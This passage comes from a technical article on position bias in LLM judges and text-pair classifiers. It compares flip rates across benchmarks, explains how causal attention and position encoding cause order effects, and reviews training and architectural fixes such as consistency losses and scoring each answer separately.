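GPT-4o mini's position preference may even have reversed. It leaned towards the second summary on SummEval, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a lean towards the first answer. A fixed position effect can't explain this, because weaker or stronger preferences between the answers would change the number of flips but not the direction in which they lean.

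The evidence for a change of direction is weak, however. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, answer A always came from GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, and answer B from GPT-4o, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, as the paper acknowledges. It is also unclear whether "A" refers to a position or a text. If the order varied between trials and "A" meant the first position, a judge that clearly favoured one text would have split its votes about evenly. But on several questions GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials, always A on some and always B on others. More likely, "A" meant GPT-4o mini's own answer throughout or the order never changed. In either case, the result cannot separate a preference for the first position from a preference for its own answer.

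### Closer answers produce more flips

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how much the choice of answers matters. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality.

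Before the main experiment, the researchers checked three small, cheap models on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3%, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. These figures include pairs that the model judged a tie in only one order. Noise alone can't explain Llama's rate, because two independent random choices among the first answer, the second answer and a tie would conflict only two thirds of the time.

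The main experiment covered 13 models. The table shows the flip rates for nine of them.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

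Across all 13 models, the average rose from about 15% on easy pairs to 41% on hard ones. The split into preference and position effect predicts this rise, but noise could also contribute, because the models ran at their default temperatures and noise has more influence when two answers are close. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines position effect and noise. They repeated the whole test ten times for two models and found almost no change in the overall score, but this doesn't rule out noise in individual verdicts, which largely averages out over thousands of pairs.

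A model with low position bias can still give inconsistent verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002 on MT-Bench, so the first and second answers won almost equally often, but its verdicts on the hard SAGE pairs were inconsistent a quarter of the time.

Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate-level researchers on 50 of the questions and found inconsistency rates of 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones. A different person judged each order, so these rates include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order, and they aren't directly comparable with the models' rates.

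### Whether newer and larger models do better

Newer models flip less often when one answer is correct, but there is no clear trend on questions of taste. Norman and colleagues compared three older models with newer ones that filled similar roles. On JudgeBench, the flip rate fell from 18.1% for GPT-4.1 to 10.5% for GPT-5.4, from 38.0% for GPT-4o mini to 19.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 14.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 8.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better accuracy can't be the only reason, because GPT-5.4 mini was right on 69.6% of the pairs, only slightly more than GPT-4o mini at 67.6%.

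On MT-Bench, only Claude Sonnet's flip rate improved, falling from 7.4% to 4.1%. GPT-5.4 flipped more often than GPT-4.1 (11.4% against 7.8%), and the two small OpenAI models flipped about equally often. Position bias didn't fall steadily either. It was 0.045 for GPT-4o, 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, and it rose from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If ties distort these figures, though, the increases may be partly due to newer models calling ties more often.

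Larger models usually flip less than smaller ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 2.2% of JudgeBench pairs and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on 8.5%. In SAGE, the largest of the three Qwen3 models was the most consistent, but the 4-billion-parameter model was more consistent than the 30-billion-parameter one.

Norman and colleagues also point to the large gap in position bias between Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.002, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.125. Size may not fully explain this gap, because they switched off Flash's reasoning but left Pro a budget of 128 reasoning tokens, which might have helped it. In SAGE, GPT-oss 120B became more consistent when Feng and colleagues raised its reasoning setting from low to high, and the two Gemini models had similar flip rates on easy pairs, 7.2% and 8.7%.

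The lowest flip rates are now about 2%, reached by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench. Switching the order changed their decisions no more often than repeating the same prompt did. Neither model was tested on SAGE or SummEval, so it is unknown whether they would do as well on closely matched answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, did much worse on such answers, with a flip rate of about 91% on SummEval compared with 12.3% on MT-Bench.

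Norman and colleagues tested no judges released after March 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a newer generation than the DeepSeek model they tested, was the most consistent of the three judges on SummEval, but it still flipped on about one pair in seven.

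## What inside the model makes a pair flip

Researchers have proposed four causes of flips. Causal attention makes a model process the first text without access to the second. Position encoding gives a word different internal values depending on where it appears. Training may teach a model that order carries meaning, as when a premise comes before a conclusion. Some pairs may also lie so close to the threshold between two answers that a tiny change switches the answer.

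These causes can act together. Attention, position encoding and training habits would explain the order effect d. Closeness to the threshold means a small m, which makes any given d more likely to flip the label.

### Causal attention on one pair

Take the pizza pair, shortened to "six pepperoni pizzas" and "six pizzas". The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes a weighted average for every token:

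new vector of token i = sum over j ≤ i of A(i, j) × (transformed vector of token j).

The weights A(i, j) are positive and add up to 1, and they depend on how well tokens i and j match. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which gives token i access only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the mask as changing a network where every token connects to every other into one where information can only flow forwards.

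When the longer text comes first, the model computes the vector for "pepperoni" from only "six" and "pepperoni", so that vector contains no information about the second text. The vector for the second "pizzas" can contain information from the whole first text, including the earlier "pizzas". The model computes its answer from the last token of the prompt, whose vector can contain information from both texts and the question.

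Before the switch, every word in the second text has a match in the first. After the switch, the model processes "six pizzas" without the other text before it, and it reads "pepperoni" after the plainer text. The vector for "pepperoni" can now reflect that the earlier text doesn't contain that word. The last token still has access to both texts, but the vectors it draws on are different.

This would fit ChatGPT's answers to the full pizza pair. But it is a guess, because outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT's vectors, and the answers on the diocese settlement changed in the opposite way. The mask makes the model process the two orders differently, but it doesn't determine which answer that difference favours.

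### How influence builds up over many layers

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model stacks many such layers. Transformers are the family of attention-based networks that includes BERT and today's chatbots. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, each token contributes a third of the last token's vector. In the second layer, the last token averages the three vectors from the first layer. The first vector is all token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1, so token 1's share rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61%.

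Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, with limits on the size of its weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. The share of each later token j shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where t is the number of layers and ε is a small positive number.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains why real models don't behave this way. A real layer adds its result to the old vector instead of replacing it. This is called a residual connection. If the layer's result has weight λ and the old vector has weight 1 − λ, each token keeps part of its own content at every step. The table continues the three-token example and shows each token's percentage share of the last vector.

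| Layers | Attention only (tokens 1, 2, 3) | Half of the old vector kept (tokens 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 45, 25, 30 |

When half of the old vector is kept, the middle token has the smallest share after two and three layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the causal mask moves influence towards the start of the input, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. Together, these effects often produce a U-shaped profile of influence.

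They tested the theory on ten open models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. For each model they measured λ in every layer, predicted how much influence each position should have, and compared this with how strongly the model's next-token probability reacted to small changes there. The average distance between prediction and measurement, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.09 over 30 combinations of model and text collection, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.60 with λ fixed at one half. The fixed value of one half in the table is therefore only an illustration.

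If two texts are in positions with different amounts of influence, switching the texts also switches how much influence each one has. This is a plausible source of d, but the model won't necessarily prefer the text with more influence. A judge that draws more on the first answer might pick up more of its strengths or more of its faults. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work.

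All three judge models that Zhang and colleagues tested on news summaries favoured the second position. On the simplest reading, a causal mask that favours early tokens would have produced the opposite bias, so a model's position bias can differ from the one expected from its mask.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from lists of up to 160 candidates. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved towards earlier positions, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. The models distributed their attention over the list in very different ways, but their choices all clustered near the beginning, so a model's attention is a poor guide to what it will choose.

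### Position encoding, and models without a causal mask

Order effects have sources other than the causal mask. BERT has no causal mask, so every word can draw on every other word in both texts from the first layer. BERT classifiers still flip, including those that Kumar and Joshi trained on both orders of every pair.

BERT represents word order through position encoding. It adds a vector for each word's position to the word's own vector, so "pizzas" starts out with a different vector as the third word than as the tenth. BERT also adds a vector marking which of the two sentences the word belongs to, and switching the sentences changes this vector too.

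Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. Before calculating how well two tokens match, the model rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. The result depends on the distance between the tokens, and switching the texts changes that distance. Suppose two matching words are the third word of an eight-word sentence and the second word of a five-word sentence. They are 8 + 2 − 3 = 7 places apart with the longer sentence first, and 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 places apart with the shorter one first. Switching the texts also changes each text's distance from the final answer.

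Kumar and Joshi attribute inconsistency partly to position encoding, but they also cite earlier findings that models perform poorly without it. If a model without a mask had no information about position, its attention averages would be the same for any arrangement of the same words. Switching two sentences wouldn't change its decision, but the model also couldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

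Wu and colleagues separated the effect of the mask from that of position encoding in a small artificial network. Its input was a list of eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of the listed item in the same class as the query. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Wu and colleagues then compared accuracy on test lists that contained identical items and differed only in the position of the correct match.

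Networks with a causal mask were more accurate when the match came early, and this bias grew as layers were added, with every kind of position encoding tested. The training data did not favour early items, so the architecture alone was enough to create a bias. Position encodings that weaken the link between distant tokens reduced the bias.

One such encoding subtracts a fixed penalty k from the match score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with this encoding, influence peaks about t / (e^k − 1) tokens back in a network with t layers. With k = 0.5, the peak is about 3 tokens back after 2 layers and 49 after 32. A deeper model can therefore favour a different part of the prompt than a shallower one, even if every layer in both favours nearby words equally strongly.

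In another experiment, the match was always first or last during training. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding became biased towards the first position only. Networks with position encoding learned to favour both ends, with or without a mask. This resembles BERT, where position encoding lets the model respond to order and the training data influence how it responds.

Removing the causal mask may still help. In both CALUM and BECEL, Jang and colleagues found that models that read text in both directions were generally more consistent than GPT-2. But those models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mask.

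### Giving the model the prompt twice

A causal model can use the second text when it processes the first if the prompt contains both texts twice. With texts x and y, the input becomes x, y, x, y. The second copy of x comes after the first copy of y, so its vectors can contain information from both texts.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, the whole prompt twice and asked them to answer without reasoning. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four improvements and about as many losses.

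The pattern of the gains fits the causal-attention account. Leviathan and colleagues ran three multiple-choice exams with the question before the options and with the options before the question. Repeating the prompt helped more when the options came first, where the model would otherwise have processed them without access to the question. In another test, the prompt listed 50 names, followed by an instruction to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt let the model process the names again with the instruction available, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

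A longer prompt isn't enough to produce these gains, since adding full stops until the prompt was as long as the repeated version didn't improve accuracy. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) repeated only the question in reading tasks and found no effect. That also fits, because the model still gets the passage only once, although the tasks differed from those of Leviathan and colleagues.

A third copy of the prompt often brought a further large improvement on the two tests with lists of names or numbers. Every token in the second copy already has access to the whole prompt, so the third copy must help in some other way, perhaps by giving the model more steps to process the same content.

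When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 tests, improving results in 5 of them. They expected this because a model that reasons often begins by restating the prompt, and so already repeats the texts.

These experiments all measured accuracy, and none tested whether swapping two texts changes the model's decision. Repetition should reduce flips if they arise because the model processes the first text without access to the second. It may not eliminate them, because x, y, x, y and y, x, y, x still end with different texts and put every word in a different position. Running both orders of each pair in a paraphrase dataset, with and without repetition, would test the causal-attention account more directly than any of the experiments above.

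### Habits learned from text

The order of sentences often has a meaning in the text that models learn from. For example, a question comes before its answer, and a premise before its conclusion. A model that learns these conventions may apply them even to two sentences that play the same role.

Most of the classifiers in CALUM seemed to treat the first sentence as the premise whatever its tag, which is some evidence that they relied on position.

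Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) conclude in *Lost in the Middle* that training can bias a model towards either the beginning or the end of its input. Training on tasks that require recalling information from anywhere in a long input led the model to favour the beginning. Training on tasks weighted towards recent information led it to favour the end, and training on both produced the U-shaped pattern. Architectures that process text from left to right encouraged a bias towards the beginning, while those that process it in both directions weakened position biases.

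Experiments on larger models also suggest that training affects how often pairs flip. Fierro and colleagues' ten instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7b have the same architecture as the original, but most flipped more often, so training must have changed d, m or both. The prompt and task also matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on MT-Bench but an extreme one on news summaries.

However, none of this shows which habit a chatbot uses when it compares two paraphrases. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models on text with opposite conventions, such as summaries placed before or after their articles, and checking whether the models' flips also go in opposite directions.

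### Switching off parts of the model

Researchers can look for which parts of a trained model contribute to order effects. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights in parallel. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ranked the heads in 41 open judge models by their contribution to position bias and switched off the highest-ranked ones.

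Switching off selected attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks, by 51%. A small set of heads therefore accounts for a substantial part of position bias across benchmarks.

Editing the model changed its output, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but around half of the bias usually remained. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, meaning it reached the verdict through later parts of the model. More of it passed through the layers that process each token separately than through other attention heads. A common method that scores each part only by its direct contribution to the output often identified the wrong parts.

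Another experiment tested when the model settles on a verdict by copying internal values from one run into another. Copying them could typically change the verdict starting about 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict could not be read directly from those values until about 91%. The decision therefore seems to form in the middle of the model, not in the final step that selects a letter.

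The experiment doesn't show why those heads respond to position, since the causal mask, position encoding and training all shape what a head does. The experiment measured only the average bias towards one position, so its effect on flips in the other direction, or on order-invariant tasks, is unknown.

### Pairs close to the threshold

The indecision account predicts more flips when two answers are close in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest in such cases, and the results for SAGE's hard pairs also fit the prediction. These results compare groups of pairs. A stricter test would use the closeness of the model's decision on a single pair to predict whether that pair will flip.

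Shaik and colleagues ran this test on four small open judges. They started with 620 JudgeBench pairs and kept the 534 for which every judge gave a properly formatted verdict in both orders. They then tried to predict each flip using only information from the original order.

One predictor was the gap between the scores (logits) for the two verdicts, which should be small when the judge is undecided. Another was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The activations were the vector from which the model was about to produce its verdict, taken at one of four depths. If h is that vector, the probe estimates the probability of a flip as

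1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe learned from pairs whose flips were known and was then tested on pairs from other questions. It never received activations from the switched order.

The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that flipped than to a random pair that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

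| Judge | Flip rate | Verdicts changed by repeating the order | Verdicts changed by switching | AUROC, score gap | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 0.577 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 0.657 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.743 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 0.518 | 0.621 |

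The repeat control rules out random variation between runs, but it doesn't show that the judges were sensitive only to order. They wrote brief reasoning before each verdict, and a small change early in that reasoning could have led to a different conclusion. Adding a blank line or rewording the instructions might also have changed some verdicts. Testing such changes while keeping the order fixed would show how many of the flipped pairs were sensitive to small prompt changes in general.

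### How far indecision explains the flips

The score gap predicted flips moderately well for Qwen3-8B and hardly at all for Llama. If the simplest indecision account were right, it would predict them better. Suppose the position effect b is the same for every pair and favours the first answer. As before, a pair flips when the preference q lies between −b and b, so the original score gap in favour of the first answer, q + b, lies between 0 and 2b. The judge would therefore flip on every pair where it originally chose the first answer by less than 2b, and on no others. Among pairs with the same original choice, the size of the gap would separate flips from stable verdicts perfectly.

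Shaik and colleagues compared pairs on which the judge originally chose the same answer position, and found that the score gap predicted flips with an AUROC of only 0.509 to 0.618. For Qwen3-8B, this restriction lowered the AUROC from 0.743 to 0.592, so much of the gap's earlier success came from reflecting which position the judge had picked. Either the effect of order varies widely from pair to pair, or the gap is a poor measure of how undecided the judge was.

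The second possibility is realistic because the judges wrote their reasoning before their verdict. A judge might begin almost undecided, write a sentence in favour of one answer, and then choose that answer with a large gap. The gap would then mainly reflect how well the verdict matched the reasoning. Measuring the gap in judges that answer immediately would avoid this problem.

The probe did better than the gap for all four judges. It also beat, by 0.062 to 0.113, a predictor that combined the gap, the judge's stated confidence, the original choice, and the difference in length between the answers. When Shaik and colleagues compared only pairs with the same original choice, the probe's lead grew to between 0.108 and 0.126.

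This success doesn't refute the indecision account, because the activations may contain a better measure of indecision than the final scores do. The judges' accuracy is compatible with that. In the original order they were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs that didn't flip but only 47% to 51% of those that did. A figure near 50% is what one would expect if the judges had little idea which of the two answers was correct. (It doesn't mean that switching lowered accuracy, since exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right.)

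Without further training, the probe predicted flips on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons with an AUROC of 0.685 to 0.853, so it relied at least partly on features that JudgeBench and MT-Bench share.

### Why predicting a flip doesn't explain it

The probe could predict flips without detecting anything that causes them. Suppose the activations record that a question is about advanced mathematics, and judges flip more often on such questions because they can't work out the answer. The probe could then predict flips from the topic, but erasing the topic from the activations just before the verdict might not change any verdicts.

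Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that information can be decoded from a model's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. A probe supports only the claim about decoding. In their experiments, how early an edit could change a judge's verdict barely correlated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that judge's accuracy.

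Shaik and colleagues claim only that flips can be predicted from activations, not that the activations cause them. To test for a cause, researchers could change the activations along the probe's direction w and check whether the judge then gives the same verdict in both orders. They would also need to make equally large changes in random directions, because a judge close to the threshold may change its verdict after almost any disturbance.

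## Models trained or rebuilt to ignore order

Researchers have tried two ways to make a model's decision independent of text order. One is to penalize the model during training when its output changes after a switch. This lowers the flip rate but doesn't guarantee the same answer for both orders of a new pair. The other is to change how the model processes the texts so that both orders lead to the same calculation. This guarantees the same answer for both orders of every pair, although that answer can still be wrong.

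### A penalty for disagreement

Kumar and Joshi took the first approach in 2022, with classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a number called the loss, which is larger when its predictions are worse. Kumar and Joshi ran each pair through the classifier in both orders and used this loss:

loss = CE(x, y) + CE(y, x) + λ × D(p, q).

CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary measure of error, which equals −ln of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. D measures how far apart the output distributions p and q are, where p is the output for one order and q is the output for the other. The weight λ sets how much this difference counts.

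Suppose that two sentences are paraphrases, and the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The two errors are 0.11 and 0.92, which add up to 1.02. A classifier that gave "yes" 0.6 in both orders would have the same total error, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. The ordinary loss therefore treats a flip and two correct answers as equally good. The third term separates them. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one of the two measures that Kumar and Joshi tried, it is

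D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.6) = 0.55

for the flip and zero for the classifier that gives 0.6 both times.

Kumar and Joshi raised λ from 0 to 100 during training so that the classifier would learn the task before the penalty became large. At λ = 100, the flipped pair has a loss of about 56. If the classifier gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 in both orders, it would be wrong twice, but its loss would be 3.2. Late in training, a disagreement between the two orders therefore raises the loss far more than a consistent mistake does.

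The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, compares each of p and q with their average. It is 0.15 in the example, and for small differences it is about a quarter of the KL value. Kumar and Joshi were surprised that KL led to slightly more agreement than JS, and left the explanation to future work. A likely reason is that KL is the larger penalty at the same λ.

Each classifier was trained on the paraphrase datasets QQP, MRPC and PAWS together. Sentence pairs in PAWS often share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning. The table shows the results for BERT in percent. The last three rows come from further training on other tasks.

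| | Ordinary loss | With KL penalty | With JS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label in both orders, QQP | 96.6 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Same label in both orders, PAWS | 96.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Same label in both orders, MRPC | 91.1 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Accuracy, QQP | 89.5 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| Accuracy, PAWS | 91.1 | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| Accuracy, MRPC | 78.3 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| Accuracy, SST-2 (sentiment of one sentence) | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
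| Accuracy, QNLI | 87.9 | 71.2 | 74.5 |
| Accuracy, RTE | 63.0 | 51.6 | 50.2 |

The KL penalty cut BERT's flip rate on MRPC from 8.9% to 2.3%, and RoBERTa's fell by a similar amount. The typical gap between BERT's confidence scores for the two orders of an MRPC pair also shrank, from about 0.13 to less than 0.02.

The classifiers with the ordinary loss had also trained on every pair in both orders, so seeing reversed examples was not enough to stop the flips. Such training teaches a classifier the right label for each order separately, and the classifier can still label an unfamiliar pair correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. The penalty directly compares the outputs for the two orders.

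### What the agreement cost

Kumar and Joshi write that their method did not significantly reduce accuracy or F1 on the three paraphrase datasets. The claim is fair for the JS version, which gained 0.2 points on QQP and lost 0.6 on PAWS and 1.7 on MRPC, but hard to accept for the KL version, which lost 2.4, 3.1 and 5.3 points.

The size of the test sets matters here. QQP has 36,384 test pairs, so 2.4 points is about 870 extra errors. If the penalty had no real effect on accuracy, the standard deviation of this difference could be at most 191, the square root of the number of pairs. The loss is more than four times that. On PAWS it is nearly three times the equivalent limit. The drop on MRPC is the largest in points, but with 366 test pairs it amounts to only about 19 errors, so chance is a more plausible explanation there. (These calculations cover the choice of test pairs, not differences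 between training runs, of which there were four.)

The MRPC scores also suggest that the KL version answered "yes" more often. Its accuracy fell by 5.3 points, but its F1 fell by only 2.0, from 82.7 to 80.7. These scores imply that, in every 100 pairs, correct "yes" answers rose from about 52 to 56, while correct "no" answers fell from about 26 to 17. A classifier that always answers "yes" never changes its answer when the sentences are switched, so some of the extra agreement on MRPC may come from the shift toward "yes".

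An evaluator examined pairs on which the ordinary BERT classifiers had flipped, 30 from each dataset. The JS version corrected 26 of the 30 on QQP, 26 on MRPC and 23 on PAWS. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because any retrained classifier would probably do better on pairs chosen because another classifier failed on them.

The largest losses came on QNLI and RTE, where the two texts have different roles. Kumar and Joshi trained the finished paraphrase classifiers further on these tasks. Starting from the KL version, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 71.2% on QNLI, and on RTE it fell to 51.6%, about chance. They advise against using consistency training before such tasks. A model that has learned to ignore order may struggle to learn it again, but this probably doesn't fully explain the loss on QNLI, where the question is recognisable in either position. The penalty may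 have damaged other features that the task needs. The method is therefore risky for a model that has to do many tasks, though these losses don't matter if the model is only needed to classify paraphrases.

### Rewarding a judge for being right twice

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to judge models that reason before giving a verdict. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each question and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The standard reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the consistency version, the judge earned 1 only if it chose the better answer in both orders. Giving the same wrong verdict in both orders therefore earned nothing, whereas it avoids the penalty in Kumar and Joshi's loss.

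This reward requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 such pairs. For the 17,000 based on ordinary chatbot requests, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. The other 5,000 were based on mathematics problems, and the worse answer had the wrong result.

They trained the judges from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The figures are percentages of pairs.

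| Training of the 8B judge | Right in one order | Right in the other | Right in both | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Training on both orders left the flip rate unchanged, which supports the finding from BERT that reversed examples alone have little effect. The consistency reward lowered the flip rate by eight points but didn't make the judge more accurate in either order. Compared with the version trained on both orders, the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, and the share it got wrong in both rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. So slightly more than half of the pairs that stopped flipping became wrong in both orders.

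On JudgeBench, the consistency reward lowered the flip rate only from 27.7% to 26.0%, or about six pairs out of 350. The judge was still right on 52.3% of pairs in one order and 64.6% in the other. Using a larger model lowered the flip rate more than the reward did. A 70-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders, without the consistency reward, flipped on 21.9% of the PPE pairs and 20.6% of the JudgeBench pairs.

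### Cleaning up the training comparisons

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, changed the training data instead of the reward. They measured agreement between orders as commutativity, defined as one minus the flip rate. Commutativity ranged from 52.8% for Zephyr-7B to 78.1% for Gemma-2-9B among ten models tested on judging the coherence of news summaries. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not reliably raise it. Reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B's commutativity from 79.9% to 46.1% on a task that involved identifying which of two events in a story came later.

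Liu and colleagues suspected that contradictory training data was part of the problem, because people who compare texts often disagree with each other and with themselves. Their method, REPAIR, ranks the items by each one's wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then replaces the original comparisons with ones generated from the ranking, so the new comparisons cannot contradict each other.

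Suppose that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat D. A scores 1, B and C score 0, and D scores −1. In the new data, A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Three comparisons have become five, but the result between B and C is lost because REPAIR treats equal scores as unknown. This simple scoring makes the data consistent but discards some good information.

REPAIR was tested on human comparisons of summaries, with 10% of the labels reversed to imitate noisy data. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on 200 test cases.

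| Training data | Agreement with people | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 88.4% |
| Comparisons generated by REPAIR | 70.1% | 91.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the noisy comparisons, which cut the flip rate from 29.8% to 11.6%. REPAIR lowered it only to 8.8%. Training on one kind of comparison probably gave the model clearer preferences.

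REPAIR had roughly doubled the amount of training data, so Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same dataset with equal amounts. Commutativity was 79.6% after training on the noisy comparisons and 88.9% with REPAIR, a gain of 9.3 points, compared with 2.8 in the first experiment. However, agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. The baseline's commutativity also fell between the two experiments, from 88.4% to 79.6%, although the paper describes all other settings as the same. If two runs of the same training can differ by almost nine points, neither estimate of REPAIR's benefit is reliable. On a separate dataset of search results, where the model had to choose the more relevant passage, commutativity rose from 81.1% to 85.9% with REPAIR, which suggests that the benefit is real but moderate.

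### Processing each text on its own

Training can only make flips rarer. The simplest way to rule them out is to process each text without the other. A model converts text x into a vector u and text y into a vector v, and a symmetric function compares them. One such function is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … = v · u.

Suppose a classifier encodes two sentences separately as vectors u and v, computes a score from them, and answers "yes" whenever the score is above a threshold. If swapping u and v never changes the score, the classifier gives the same answer in both orders for every possible pair. A network that computes the score from u followed by v could still be sensitive to order.

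The drawback of encoding the texts separately is that the model must summarise each one before it can compare them. One PAWS sentence describes a version of a product that "is larger and has a smaller storage capacity", and the other describes one that is smaller and has a greater capacity. A classifier that reads both sentences together can check "larger" directly against "smaller". When the sentences are encoded separately, each vector has to preserve which word describes size and which describes capacity. According to earlier work that Kumar and Joshi cite, separate encoding performs worse than joint processing on tasks such as semantic similarity. But Kumar and Joshi's ordinary BERT classifier, which processes both sentences jointly, called these two paraphrases in one order and not in the other.

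A judge model can ignore order by scoring each answer separately. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one to score answers from 0 to 10, rewarding it when it gave the better answer in a pair the higher score. Switching the answers can't affect these scores, but the judge may give both answers the same score and so fail to choose between them.

| Judge | Pairs decided correctly | Ties | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
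| 8B, compares both answers, consistency reward | 43.9% | – | 28.7% |
| 8B, scores each answer | 53.8% | 9.4% | – |
| 70B, compares both answers | 61.2% | – | 21.9% |
| 70B, scores each answer | 65.0% | 13.7% | – |

In these PPE Correctness results, a comparing judge must be right in both orders to get credit for a pair. The scoring judges do better by this standard, but it gives comparing judges no credit for a flipped pair, even though one of the two verdicts is right. If a coin toss settled every tie, the 8B scoring judge would be right on 58.5% of pairs, almost exactly the accuracy of the 8B comparing judge in a single order. The 70B scoring judge would be right on 71.9%, slightly below the comparing judge's average of 72.6% over the two orders. So on this test, separate scoring removed the flips but left accuracy about the same.

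Ties are less of a problem than flips because the user can see them without running a second test. Whitehouse and colleagues found that averaging several scores for each answer made ties less common.

### Giving both texts the same positions

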